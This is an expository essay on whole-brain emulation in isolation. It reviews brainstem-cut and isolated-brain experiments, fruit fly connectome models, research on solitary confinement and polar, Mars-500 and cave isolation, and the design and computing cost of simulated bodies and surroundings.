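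The operators of an emulation with no output could read the state of every model neuron, but they would also need to know which patterns of activity amount to reasoning. If they had copied the brain without understanding it, they could not tell from the activity whether the emulation was reasoning soundly or was confused.

### Why the level of the cut matters

Whether an isolated emulation would fall permanently asleep, as the children's recordings might suggest, depends on which parts of the brain stay connected to each other. The Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer discovered this dependence in cats in the 1930s.

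Bremer cut through some cats' brainstems at the midbrain, so the forebrain received signals only from the eyes and nose. These cats showed continuous sleep-like brain activity, and their pupils were narrow, as in sleep. In other cats he cut lower, where the brain meets the spinal cord, and kept them breathing with a ventilator. These cats alternated between waking and sleeping. Bremer concluded that the higher cut caused sleep because it removed most of the sensory input. If he had been right, an emulation without senses might never wake up.

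Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found a better explanation in 1949. When they stimulated a network of neurons in the core of a cat's brainstem, the cat's slow brain waves gave way to a waking pattern. Bremer's higher cut had separated the forebrain from most of this network as well as from most of the senses. In the late 1950s, Moruzzi's group tested which loss mattered by cutting the brainstem slightly lower, halfway down the pons. The forebrain still received only sight and smell, but it kept the upper part of the network. These cats were awake most of the time, and their eyes followed objects that moved up and down. Other researchers later reported that cats with this cut could learn simple associations.

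| Where the cut was | What the cortex stayed connected to | Typical activity |
|---|---|---|
| Just beneath the cortex, in the children | Its own blood supply, sometimes smell | Slow waves for up to three years |
| Midbrain, in cats | Thalamus, sight, smell | Sleep-like |
| Middle of the pons, in cats | The same, plus the upper brainstem | Mostly awake |
| Top of the spinal cord, in cats | The whole brain and the nerves of the head | Waking and sleeping in turn |

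Even the midbrain cut did not always cause permanent sleep. In the 1960s, researchers kept cats alive for weeks after the cut, and waking patterns gradually returned.

*Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates* describes a similar division in people, whose wakefulness depends on the brainstem and whose awareness depends on the cortex and thalamus. A whole-brain scan would copy all three, so an isolated emulation should be more like the cats that stayed awake than the children's disconnected cortex.

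But the emulation would also need a working copy of the brainstem's signals. The brainstem keeps the cortex awake largely by releasing substances such as noradrenaline and acetylcholine, which change how readily neurons fire. Current brain models mostly leave out these effects. A human emulation that did the same might behave as if the connections between brainstem and cortex had been cut, even if it included all of them.

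### Animal brains on artificial circulation

In the 1960s, the American surgeon Robert White removed the brains of monkeys, kept them alive with blood from a machine or another monkey, and recorded electrical activity from them for hours. He had cut every nerve to the body and the sense organs but left the brainstem attached. These brains are probably the closest anyone has come to an isolated whole brain, though nobody could tell whether they experienced anything.

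A much better-known experiment from 2019 provides less evidence about isolation. Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues at Yale University connected the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours to an apparatus called BrainEx. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* describes how they isolated each brain above the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. A pump sent a cell-free fluid containing haemoglobin through the arteries in heartbeat-like pulses for up to six hours. According to *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, this reduced cell death and restored the brain's metabolism and the responses of its blood vessels. A few neurons that the team tested separately could still signal to each other.

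The whole brains showed no coordinated electrical activity, and *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* takes this to rule out a return of consciousness. The result does not show that a brain needs a body to produce such activity, because these brains had been without oxygen for hours and the fluid contained a drug that suppresses the firing of neurons.

In *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023) separated the circulation of the head from that of the rest of the body in living, anaesthetised pigs. A computer-controlled pump kept blood pressure, flow and pulse in the head close to each pig's own values, and the brain's electrical activity stayed nearly normal for several hours. The nerves between brain and body were intact, so the experiment cannot show what happens without their signals, but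 it does suggest that the heart is easy to replace.

Other organs may be harder to replace. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* compared isolated brains on a pump with and without a liver in the circuit. The liver helped the neurons survive and improved the brain's electrical activity. Thompson and Cosmelli would probably see this as evidence that a good vat starts to resemble a body. But an emulation might replace the liver by setting substances in the simulated blood to healthy values, and toxins would not build up unless somebody modelled them.

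### A fly brain with no body

The best-tested model of a whole brain without a body is of a fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from a wiring map of about 127,400 neurons. Each neuron has a voltage $v$, which changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g.$$

Here $v_0$ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, $g$ is the effect of recent signals from other neurons, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage changes. When $v$ reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. This raises or lowers $g$ in the neurons it connects to, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between them. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and did not train the model on behaviour.

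They then made chosen neurons in the model fire and observed which others responded. When neurons that taste sugar fired, so did the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and, using light, in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. It also predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies would inhibit feeding, and experiments confirmed this.

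Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% agreed with experiments. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the 106 types do nothing to the proboscis and a model could get those right by predicting no effect. Excluding the tests of those 106 types, the figure was 84%.

So a brain model without a body can turn some inputs into the right outputs. But the researchers supplied the inputs, and the outputs were simple reactions such as feeding and grooming. A human emulation with similarly accurate reflexes might pull its hand away from a flame but be unable to follow an argument.

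Without outside input, $g$ is zero, so $v$ settles at −52 millivolts and never reaches the −45 needed to fire. Every neuron therefore stays silent until somebody stimulates one. Shiu and colleagues say that this makes the model poor at predicting the effect of inhibitory neurons, because inhibition cannot reduce the activity of a neuron that isn't firing.

Unlike the fly model, a living brain generates activity of its own. In 2015, Saul Kato and colleagues held *C. elegans* worms still and recorded activity across much of their brains. The worms' neurons kept cycling through the patterns that normally accompany crawling forwards, reversing and turning. The fly model's silence is therefore no reason to expect an isolated human emulation to be inactive, but the emulation's builders would have to include the spontaneous activity that Shiu and colleagues left out.

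### Faults that isolation would expose

A model can also have the opposite fault and stay active when it should be quiet. Minnick and colleagues' network uses the same equations but adds the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It is silent until a weak signal from the smell receptors switches on most of its Kenyon cells, the neurons that learn smells. Unlike in a real fly, these cells keep firing after the signal stops.

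This fault did not stop the simulated fly from finding food in a virtual arena, but it did affect learning. Minnick and colleagues trained the fly to avoid a smell by weakening certain synapses whenever they gave a punishment signal. Flies that received only the punishment also learned to avoid the smell, because their Kenyon cells were firing even without the smell. After the team weakened the faulty connections, only flies that received both the smell and the punishment learned to avoid the smell.

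A human emulation could have a comparable fault that nobody noticed while it was seeing and talking. Without input, it might fall silent or repeat the same activity indefinitely, and its operators could mistake this fault for an effect of isolation. The fly results are a reason to test the emulation with short interruptions of its input before leaving it without input for long.

Missing input can also disrupt functions that seem unrelated to it. In a real fly, the neuron DNa01 turns the animal towards the side of the body the neuron is on. In the model, it turned the fly the wrong way unless the smell receptors were active. Signals from these receptors kept the leg circuits active, and steering neurons work partly by reducing activity on one side. This suggests that some background input might help a human emulation even if it carried no useful information. However, a real fly's nervous system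 has other sources of background activity, so it might steer well without smell.

### What a simulated body adds

Minnick and colleagues put 20 copies of their network, each with different starting conditions, in simulated fly bodies and let them search nine arenas for 32 odour sources. The flies reached an average of 95% of the sources. When the team shuffled every neuron's partners, the average fell to 18%. The team also recorded the leg commands from each run and played them back in a fly that started facing 30 degrees to one side. That fly reached only 2% of the sources, while flies with working senses reached 94% from the same starting position. Recorded brain commands, like recorded inputs, work only if everything else happens as it did before.

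The network contributed less to this navigation than the scores suggest. A rule that the researchers wrote, not the brain model, calculated which way to turn. It compared the odour on the left and right, then multiplied the difference by a single number from the network that represented the odour's attractiveness. In *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026), an engineer rebuilt the system and fixed that number at +1. Flies with normal, shuffled and damaged networks then did about equally well, reaching 22 to 25 of the 32 sources. His rebuild was not exact, since its normal flies had reached fewer sources than the originals. But Minnick and colleagues had also found that fixing the number restored navigation in damaged flies, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the wiring computes the turn.

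Muñoz Arias also ran the wiring of a female and a male fly in simulated bodies to see what it could do without hand-written rules. Both flies extended the proboscis when they tasted sugar and resisted when he pushed on a leg joint. They still resisted in 39 of 40 tests in which he changed the properties of the simulated muscles or replaced the muscles with motors. But neither fly could stand up or walk on six legs, and in the air both tipped over within a quarter of a second. To make them walk and fly steadily, he had to add controllers that the brain could command.

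He suggests that the models lack chemical signals, most electrical connections between neurons and the true strengths of synapses, and that the simulated bodies may also be inaccurate. An emulation with similar gaps could have intact reflexes but no coordinated behaviour, even in a good simulated body.

A fly may need little help from its brain to walk well. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that the nerve cord contains its own circuit for the walking rhythm, so even headless flies can walk. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes control of the body as spread over many local circuits. The human spinal cord also contains circuits that help with walking, and a scan of only the brain would miss them. That would matter for an emulation that had to walk in a simulated body, but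 probably not for one that only had to think.

### Company claims and trained interfaces

In March 2026, Eon Systems announced a virtual fly, which The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* described as a complete brain emulation connected to a virtual body. The brain was mainly a model by Shiu and colleagues. Futurism reported that this model had predicted the simulated fly's movements with 95% accuracy. The figure in Shiu and colleagues' paper was 91%, and it came from comparisons with real flies, without a simulated body.

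Eon Systems was more cautious in its technical account. The fly walked towards food, groomed itself and began to eat, but the company read signals from only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. It passed these signals to controllers that others had already trained to walk like a fly. The fly's vision had almost no effect on its behaviour. The company says the demonstration does not prove that a brain's structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

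Two weeks after the announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how misleading a trained controller can be. They connected a model of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly's body and trained a network to translate between them. The body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton warns that "we need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work". The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds a fly's wiring into a controller for a simulated body. A trained controller can move a body well even if the original brain would not have moved it that way.

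Models that put a worm's brain in a worm's body have also needed tuning. In 2024, Mengdi Zhao and colleagues adjusted the connection strengths in a model of 136 worm neurons to match recordings from living worms. They then joined the model to a soft body in simulated fluid, and the simulated worm zigzagged towards food as real worms do. The worm's wiring map alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads between its neurons. Shiu and colleagues say this is partly because worm neurons also signal to each other outside synapses.

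A trained interface could be even more misleading with a human emulation that communicated by text. If a language model turned the emulation's neural activity into sentences, a wise answer might come from the language model, just as the worm-driven fly's walk came from the trained network. Operators could test for this by feeding the interface scrambled neural activity. If the advice stayed just as good, it was not coming from the emulation.

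## The effects of losing human company

An emulation could have working senses and a good simulated body and still have nobody to talk to. The people closest to that position are prisoners in solitary confinement, who can see, hear and move but spend 22 to 24 hours a day alone in a cell. Antarctic crews and volunteers in sealed simulators or caves are also isolated, though most have companions and all chose to go. Each of these settings deprives people of something besides company, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from being alone.

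### How much solitary confinement harms people

Research since the early nineteenth century has found with striking consistency that solitary confinement is harmful, according to *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (Haney, 2018). Much of the evidence comes from interviews. Haney told PBS in *Solitary Confinement Is a Tried and True Torture Device* that he often met isolated prisoners through lawsuits in which a judge had ordered the prison to let him in. He tries to choose a representative sample where he can, but an interview in the cell can't show what the prisoner was like before isolation or how they would have fared in an ordinary prison.

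Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, dealt with part of this problem by including only studies that compared isolated prisoners with other prisoners. They pooled five studies of psychological symptoms, covering 4,517 people. Symptoms were 0.45 standard deviations worse among those who had been in solitary confinement. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner has worse symptoms than about two thirds of other prisoners. The difference was similar for low mood and anxiety (0.41), hostility (0.38) and psychotic symptoms (0.35). Few isolated prisoners develop a lasting psychotic illness, however.

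Solitary confinement also seems to raise the risk of self-harm and suicide. In two studies that took account of age and mental health history, isolated prisoners were more likely than other prisoners to harm themselves, by a factor of 1.56 in one study and 6.89 in the other. A study of 229,274 people released from prison found that those who had spent time in solitary were 1.78 times as likely as the rest to kill themselves within a year.

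Part of the difference exists before prisoners enter solitary. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 163,414 prisoners in which those with a mental disorder had 1.62 times the odds of being in solitary. One reason is that guards may mistake symptoms for disobedience. This selection can't easily explain the self-harm and suicide figures, because those studies adjusted for earlier mental illness or its treatment. But prisons don't assign people to solitary at random, so some unmeasured difference could remain.

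### The Colorado study

O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues expected isolated prisoners to get steadily worse. Their *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (2010) followed 270 men in Colorado, who filled in questionnaires about every three months for a year. Some were in long-term solitary confinement, and most of the comparison group had faced a hearing for it but gone back to an ordinary prison. The researchers divided both groups into men with and without mental illness, and added a group from a psychiatric prison.

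The isolated men had more symptoms than the general public from the start, as did most of the comparison groups. Symptoms eased mainly between the first and second tests. Over the year, 20% of the men improved, 7% got worse and the rest stayed about the same. The isolated men did not decline faster than the others.

Solitary Watch (2026), which campaigns against solitary confinement, quotes Haney's objection that the study's comparison groups were not comparable. Some of the comparison men later spent time in solitary, and some of the isolated men left it. In his commentary *The Effects of Solitary Confinement*, Peter Scharff Smith also asks whether isolation had already harmed the men before the study began. One of the researchers replies to the critics in *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (National Institute of Justice, 2017). She concedes that the groups mixed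 but says that no better comparison was possible without random assignment. She also says that the men had spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test.

Those 30 days matter because, if most of the harm comes in the first week, the first test would already reflect it and the later improvement would be partial recovery. O'Keefe and colleagues think it more likely that the men joined the study during a crisis that then passed, but their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

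The Colorado study and the studies that found severe harm also measured different things. Questionnaires given three months apart can miss a breakdown that lasts two weeks, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. A sample of 270 people is too small to show whether suicide, which is rare, had become more common. Conditions differed too, since men in Colorado could earn a television and extra family visits. It is therefore possible that the average prisoner in a relatively mild form of solitary changes little over a year, while a minority come to serious harm.

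Luigi and colleagues tried to limit the problems with the Colorado data by using only the first three months, when the comparison men had returned to ordinary prison and the others were still in segregation. They also point out that solitary can harm prisoners who don't get worse, by keeping them from improving. In a Danish study that followed prisoners for up to three months, those in ordinary custody became less depressed and anxious, while those in solitary did not.

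### Whether isolated prisoners can still think

The Colorado study also tested the men's thinking, with a short screening test of memory, attention and orientation that gives a score from 0 to 30. O’Keefe and colleagues report these average scores:

| Group | First test | Fifth test |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary, no mental illness | 21.7 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary prison, no mental illness | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| Solitary, mental illness | 20.8 | 23.5 |
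| Ordinary prison, mental illness | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| Psychiatric prison | 21.0 | 23.4 |

Every group improved, probably because the men had practised the test, and the amount of improvement did not differ significantly by where they lived. Giguère and colleagues describe an earlier pooled analysis that also found no effect of solitary confinement on cognitive functioning. However, that analysis relied heavily on the Colorado data, so it provides little independent confirmation.

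A screening test would detect serious confusion but not a loss of judgment or inventiveness, and open-ended thinking suffered most in the sensory deprivation experiments. After a year, an emulation that had lost only human company would probably still know where it was and be able to follow a question. Nobody has tested whether isolated prisoners could still plan a complicated project.

### Antarctic crews

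People who spend the winter at an Antarctic station have only a few companions, and for months nobody can arrive or leave. Researchers studied a crew of nine who spent 14 months at the German station Neumayer III. The review *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* reports that the crew's dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, shrank by an average of 7.2%. The hippocampus is used for memory and navigation. The crew's spatial processing and selective attention also declined, as did their levels of a protein that supports the growth of neurons.

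The same review describes crews at Concordia, a station high on the polar plateau, who lost grey matter in the hippocampus and several other brain areas. The loss had partly reversed five months after they left, and crew members who slept well lost less.

However, *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions* followed a crew at high altitude in Antarctica and found no decline in their thinking. The paper attributes this partly to the crew's freedom to nap. The study had no control group and did not test the crew before the expedition, so it could have missed an early decline.

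These groups are small, and it is not clear that a lack of human company caused the changes in their brains. *COVID-19—The largest isolation study in history*, by the Neumayer researchers, lists environmental deprivation alongside physical and social isolation. People at the station see the same rooms and the same few faces, and go for weeks without a sunrise. Stress could also be responsible, because the hippocampus has many receptors for stress hormones.

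An emulation would show such changes only if its model let connections between neurons grow with use and shrink without it. Leaving this out would prevent the shrinkage, but would probably also keep the emulation from learning much.

### Mars-500

In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. The project, Mars-500, imitated a flight to Mars and back, with limited supplies and a delay on messages to the control room. The men could see and hear each other every day. They could in principle have quit, but none did.

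Mathias Basner and colleagues gave the crew questionnaires and an alertness test every week and published the results in 2014. Two of the six men showed no disturbance or distress during the 17 months. Another reported symptoms of depression most weeks. One had lasting insomnia and often did badly on the alertness test, and two slept and woke at different times from the rest of the crew. The men reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with each other.

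Brain scans after the simulation showed changes near the right temporoparietal junction in white matter, the tissue that carries signals between brain areas. *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* says that researchers attributed the changes to cramped quarters and an unstimulating environment, not to loneliness.

The quarrels with mission control may be the most relevant finding for a group of emulations. Emulations living together in a simulation might get on well with each other but come to resent or distrust the people who run them. The six men's different reactions also suggest that one emulation's good spirits may not predict another's.

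### Time in caves

People who live alone in caves lose track of the date. In 1962, the French geologist Michel Siffre spent two months in an Alpine cave without a clock. He telephoned his team on the surface whenever he woke, ate or went to bed, but they never told him the time. When they fetched him on 14 September, he thought it was 20 August. During one call he tried to count to 120 at one number a second, and took about five minutes.

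Siffre stayed in a Texan cave for about six months in 1972 and became deeply depressed. He later said that he could not remember what he had done a day or two before. The Spanish climber Beatriz Flamini, however, said that she had not wanted to leave her cave. She spent some 500 days there, apart from about a week in a tent while technicians repaired equipment, and read about 60 books. When she came out in April 2023, she believed that 160 to 170 days had passed. Both were adventurers who chose to go, so neither shows how a typical person would react.

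People can lose track of time even when they have company. In the 2021 Deep Time experiment, 15 people spent 40 days together in a French cave without clocks or daylight, and most of them thought about 30 days had passed. The lack of clocks and daylight is therefore a better explanation for losing track of time than the lack of company. An emulation could avoid the problem with a clock and a calendar, though it would need to see both outside time and its own subjective time.

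### Being alone, being bored and being trapped

Loneliness, monotony and the lack of a way out could each cause the effects that people report. The settings combine them differently:

| Setting | Company | Variety | Way out | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary confinement | Almost none | Very little | None | Worse mood, more self-harm |
| Antarctic winter | A small crew | Little | None for months | Brain changes, mixed test results |
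| Mars-500 | Five others | Little | Could quit | Poor sleep or low mood in some |
| Lone cave stays | None | Little, no daylight | Could ask to come out | Lost track of time, mood varied |
| Deep Time | 14 others | A large cave, no daylight | Could ask to come out | Lost track of time |

Being alone seems to matter by itself. In 2020, Livia Tomova and colleagues reported an experiment in which 40 people each spent ten hours in a room without any human contact, but with puzzles and other things to do. Afterwards they felt lonelier and wanted company. When they saw pictures of people enjoying themselves together, an area of the midbrain involved in craving responded much as it did to pictures of food after ten hours without eating. Boredom and fear of being stuck are unlikely causes, because they had things to do and knew they would be out by evening. However, craving company after ten hours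 alone is much less serious than a breakdown.

The crews' brain changes, by contrast, occurred in people who had company, so monotony, darkness, poor sleep or stress may be more important there.

The effect of being trapped is harder to judge, because the people who cannot leave are mostly prisoners, who are also poorer, sicker and worse treated than polar scientists. In a Louisiana survey summarised by Giguère and colleagues, prisoners in solitary as a punishment were 1.97 times as likely to harm themselves as those in solitary for administrative reasons or their own protection. Both groups lacked company, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the harsher rules, the sense of being punished, or the kind of person who breaks prison rules. Some researchers blame most of the harm of solitary on how guards treat prisoners.

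Siffre became depressed even though he was free to leave. No study has kept people alone for months in varied, comfortable surroundings that they could leave at will, which would show most clearly what a lack of company does. Until one does, it would be prudent to guard an emulation against monotony, confinement and isolation by giving it varied things to do, a button that pauses it or calls somebody, and company.

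### Visitors and other emulations

The most obvious company for the emulation would be people it already knows, who could visit through a screen or in a simulated room and bring news and opinions from outside. But a fast emulation would find talking with visitors as painfully slow as exchanging letters with them.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* compares a fast emulation to somebody shut in a room where a year passes for each day outside. The essay notes that an emulation can slow to normal speed during a visit, so the conversation would feel natural. The gaps between visits would still feel very long unless the emulation also stayed slow or paused then, but then its operators would lose most of the benefit of its speed.

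Other emulations could run at the same speed and provide constant company, like the members of a polar crew. But organisers choose polar crews partly for their ability to live together, whereas the first people scanned might have little in common beyond the quality of their scans. A small, isolated group can also convince itself of a mistaken idea because no outsider is there to challenge it.

### Copies as company

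An emulation could also have copies of itself for company. Nobody has ever met a copy of themselves, so the following is an inference from what copies would have in common.

Two copies started from the same saved state would remember the same childhood, get the same jokes and care about the same people. They would not have to explain themselves, and each could be sure the other understood what it was like to wake up as an emulation. If loneliness is mainly a lack of someone who understands and responds, a copy might relieve it better than a stranger.

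At first, however, the copies would have nothing to tell each other. If the program contained no randomness and their rooms were identical, they would even start speaking at the same moment and say the same words. The operators would have to give them different tasks, books or rooms so that they had something to talk about. Even then, a copy could not replace a husband or a daughter. Both copies would miss the same person, and because they had the same temperament, they might become depressed for the same reasons at the same time.

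Copies would also be poor at catching certain kinds of mistake. Suppose an adviser is wrong about one question in five. If three unrelated advisers make their mistakes independently and vote, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104,$$

or about one time in ten. Three copies that are wrong about the same questions are still wrong one time in five, and their agreement would make the mistake look more trustworthy.

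Real copies would fall somewhere between these cases. If one misread a figure because its attention wandered, another would probably notice, since its attention would wander at different moments. But they could not correct a false belief that they all held when the operators saved the original. For example, three copies of the tax lawyer could correct each other's arithmetic and still all apply a tax rate that the legislature had repealed.

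## Giving an emulation a simulated body and surroundings

Emulations that keep each other company need voices, ears and somewhere to meet. Their operators could provide these in software by connecting each brain model to a simulated body, and each body to a simulated place.

### From a movement to a sensation

Suppose an emulation reaches for a cup. In the system that Sandberg and Bostrom describe, the following happens:

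1. The brain model produces the signals that a brain would send towards the muscles of the arm and hand.
2. The body model turns these signals into muscle contractions and calculates how the arm moves.
3. The environment model calculates when the fingers touch the cup, how hard they press, and whether the cup slides or lifts.
4. Sensory models calculate what the eyes, ears and skin would now receive.
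5. The body model converts the results into nerve signals, adds information about the position of the arm, and passes everything to the brain model, which adjusts the grip.

The steps after the first supply $h$, the way the world responds to what the brain does. The cycle has to repeat quickly. Thirty updates a second may be enough for vision, but realistic touch may need a thousand or more.

Another program would coordinate the models, make backups and keep intruders out. The environment model is the most convenient place to connect the emulation to the outside world. For example, a client's letter could appear on a simulated desk, and the emulation could answer it with a simulated pen.

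Programmers can simplify some parts of the loop. In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg says that software could imitate how the outer ear changes a sound without modelling the ear itself. But people see by moving their eyes, so sending pictures straight to the visual part of the brain would not feel like seeing. The simulated body also needs momentum, because without it the limbs would probably move too quickly to control.

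### Adequate and convincing simulations

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish adequate from convincing simulations. An adequate body gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, while a convincing one feels nearly or exactly like the original. Adequate surroundings let the emulation interact well enough for researchers to test it, while convincing surroundings are hard or impossible for it to tell from reality.

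They think an emulation might need convincing surroundings only for its long-term mental wellbeing. A person could perhaps adapt to merely adequate surroundings, but would probably find them confining or lacking in sensory stimulation.

Simulated surroundings can be convincing without being physically accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom cite research in which people accepted a 20% change in an object's length when they were not attending to it, and 3% when they were. Eating may be harder to simulate than seeing because it combines taste, smell and texture, so a plausible meal might need a detailed model of what is in the mouth. Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest deliberately leaving out some realistic features, such as the pain of inflammation.

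However, convincing surroundings can still be bad to live in. A perfect simulation of a solitary confinement cell would probably harm the emulation much as a real cell harms a prisoner. A cruder world with friends, varied work and a way out might be much better for it, even if the emulation could always tell that the world was simulated. Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction helps estimate how much computing power a simulation needs, but operators concerned about wellbeing should also ask what the emulation can do in its surroundings and with whom.

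### What the body and senses would cost

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a detailed simulation of the body would take about 100 TFLOPS (trillion arithmetical operations a second). They scaled up a simulation of 30 upper-limb muscles, which took one processor 240 seconds per frame, to the body's roughly 600 muscles. They estimated that convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred TFLOPS. Most of this was for vision, since simulating all the sound in a two-metre cube would take at most 16 TFLOPS.

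If the senses take 500 TFLOPS, the total is

$$100 + 500 = 600 \text{ TFLOPS} = 6 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations per second}.$$

The brain's share depends on how much detail the model needs:

| What the brain model represents | Operations per second for the brain | Body and senses as a percentage of this |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ | 60% |
| Individual neurons that fire | $10^{18}$ | 0.06% |
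| Electrical activity within each neuron | $10^{22}$ | 0.000006% |

Sandberg and Bostrom say that simulating the surroundings would take a minuscule fraction of the computing power needed for the brain. This is true if the brain model represents individual neurons, as most proposals for emulation do, but not if it represents only groups of them. Running everything a hundred times faster would take a hundred times as much computing power for each part, so the percentages would stay the same.

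An adequate body would be much cheaper. By 2008, an ordinary workstation could already run a model with 200 rigid bones and simulated muscles.

Computers have become far more powerful since then. The 600 TFLOPS would have used about a third of the peak capacity of Roadrunner, the record-breaking supercomputer of 2008. El Capitan, a more recent machine described by Zanichelli and colleagues, has about 2,900 times the required capacity. They also say that a single modern graphics processor is fast enough to run a simplified model of a mouse brain, which they estimate needs around 100 TFLOPS, the same as the 2008 figure for simulating a human body. These comparisons are rough, because manufacturers often quote speeds for less precise arithmetic, and moving data in and out of memory can slow a simulation.

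The software has improved too. Researchers can use OpenSim to model muscles and bones, and MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics, to calculate contact between objects quickly. Limited computing power is therefore no longer a good reason to leave an emulation without a body. It is harder to know which signals the simulated body should send to the brain. Sandberg told Gizmodo that most of the chemicals that reach the brain from the body change slowly and are easy to simulate, but that working out what makes the body produce more or less of them is difficult.

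### A generic body or the original one

Operators could give every emulation the same standard body, or rebuild each donor's own. Zanichelli and colleagues set out arguments for both.

One argument for rebuilding a person's original body is that skills depend on it. A pianist's movements fit the length of her fingers and the weight of her arms, and some of what she learned may be in her spinal cord, so she might play badly in a different body. The other main argument is that hormones and other substances from the body constantly influence the brain, so standard body chemistry might change her temperament.

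The argument for a generic body is that memories and lasting personality traits are in the brain, while the body mostly affects passing states such as mood. People who lose limbs or organs, or receive artificial replacements for the inner ear or retina, remain the same people. The brain also has orderly maps of the senses and muscles, so engineers would know roughly where each signal should go. On this view, an adequate body is enough if the emulation can adapt to it.

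An emulation's ability to adapt to a new body depends on how the brain model handles learning. The simplified models for which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate computing needs leave out long-term changes in synapses and therefore could not form new memories. An emulation built on such a model could not retrain its movements for a new body, so it would need an accurate copy of its old one. An emulation that could learn might do well in a standard body.

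Operators could also combine the two. Engineers can already fit a model of muscles and bones to a particular person with MRI scans, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest checking a simulated body against signals recorded from nerves and the spinal cord. They note that the cord weighs only 2.5% as much as the brain and has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons. Scanning it would therefore add very little work. If technicians attached a standard cord instead, the emulation might be practically paralysed for months of subjective time while it relearned how to move.

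An exact copy of the body at death would often be a poor choice. A donor who dies at 85 may have worn joints and failing eyes, and would probably rather have the body they had at 40. People remain the same person even as their bodies change a great deal over a lifetime, so the operators should have some freedom over the body's shape and health. They should probably be more careful with its chemistry, which can change how a person feels within minutes.

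### How well people adapt to new bodies and senses

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi as evidence that movements fit a particular body. Volunteers reached for targets while holding the handle of a robot arm that pushed their hand off course. Their movements were badly bent at first but became nearly straight again with practice. When the pushing stopped, the volunteers briefly erred in the opposite direction. Their skills fit their limbs, but they could adjust quickly to a changed limb, which is encouraging for giving an emulation a generic body.

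People can also learn to use a greatly reduced sense. A cochlear implant uses about 12 to 22 electrodes to replace the signals of thousands of sensory cells in the inner ear. Many people who went deaf as adults say voices sound robotic at first, but most understand speech much better within months, though music often remains disappointing. Adults who were born deaf usually benefit much less, probably because their brains never learned to interpret sound. An emulation of a hearing adult would have the advantage of that earlier learning.

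Touch can even partly replace sight. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a television camera to 400 vibrating points in the back of a chair. Blind volunteers learned to recognise objects from the pattern on their skin. They came to perceive the objects as in front of them, but only if they controlled the camera themselves. This suggests that an emulation might learn to use strange sensory signals, provided that the signals change consistently when it moves.

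Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation could learn to use an extra pair of arms, though only with a fair amount of training. An experiment reported by Paulina Kieliba and colleagues in 2021 supports a modest version of this. They gave volunteers a robotic extra thumb, controlled by pressing with the toes. After five days of practice, the volunteers could use it with their own fingers to pick up several objects at once.

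A new body might also change how an emulation perceives the world. In 2013, Domna Banakou and colleagues used virtual reality to give adults the body of a four-year-old, which moved when they did. The adults overestimated the size of objects, more so than when they had an adult body of the same height. The experiment was short, and nobody knows what years in such a body would do.

In 2007, Elaine Biddiss and Tom Chau reviewed 25 years of research on artificial arms and found that about a quarter of adults stopped using theirs. The arms were often heavy and gave little or no feeling. A simulated arm could avoid both problems, because its software could send the brain model the full set of nerve signals.

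The same is true of the nausea that virtual reality often causes. A headset shows movement that the inner ear does not detect, but an emulation's operators could simulate the signals from the inner ear too. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to take very little computing power.

These people each changed one part of themselves and kept the rest, while an emulation would have to adapt to a whole new body at once. But its new body could imitate the old one much more closely than a vibrating chair imitates an eye. The evidence makes it likely that an emulation could learn to see and move in an adequate body, but it is much less informative about whether the emulation would like living in one for decades.

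### Hanson's virtual world

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson says that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. But he thinks that crude fingers and crude eyes or ears might be enough to make its life worth living and let it write novels or do mathematics. He adds that with a better robot body or virtual reality, it could eventually do most jobs and would miss its original body much less.

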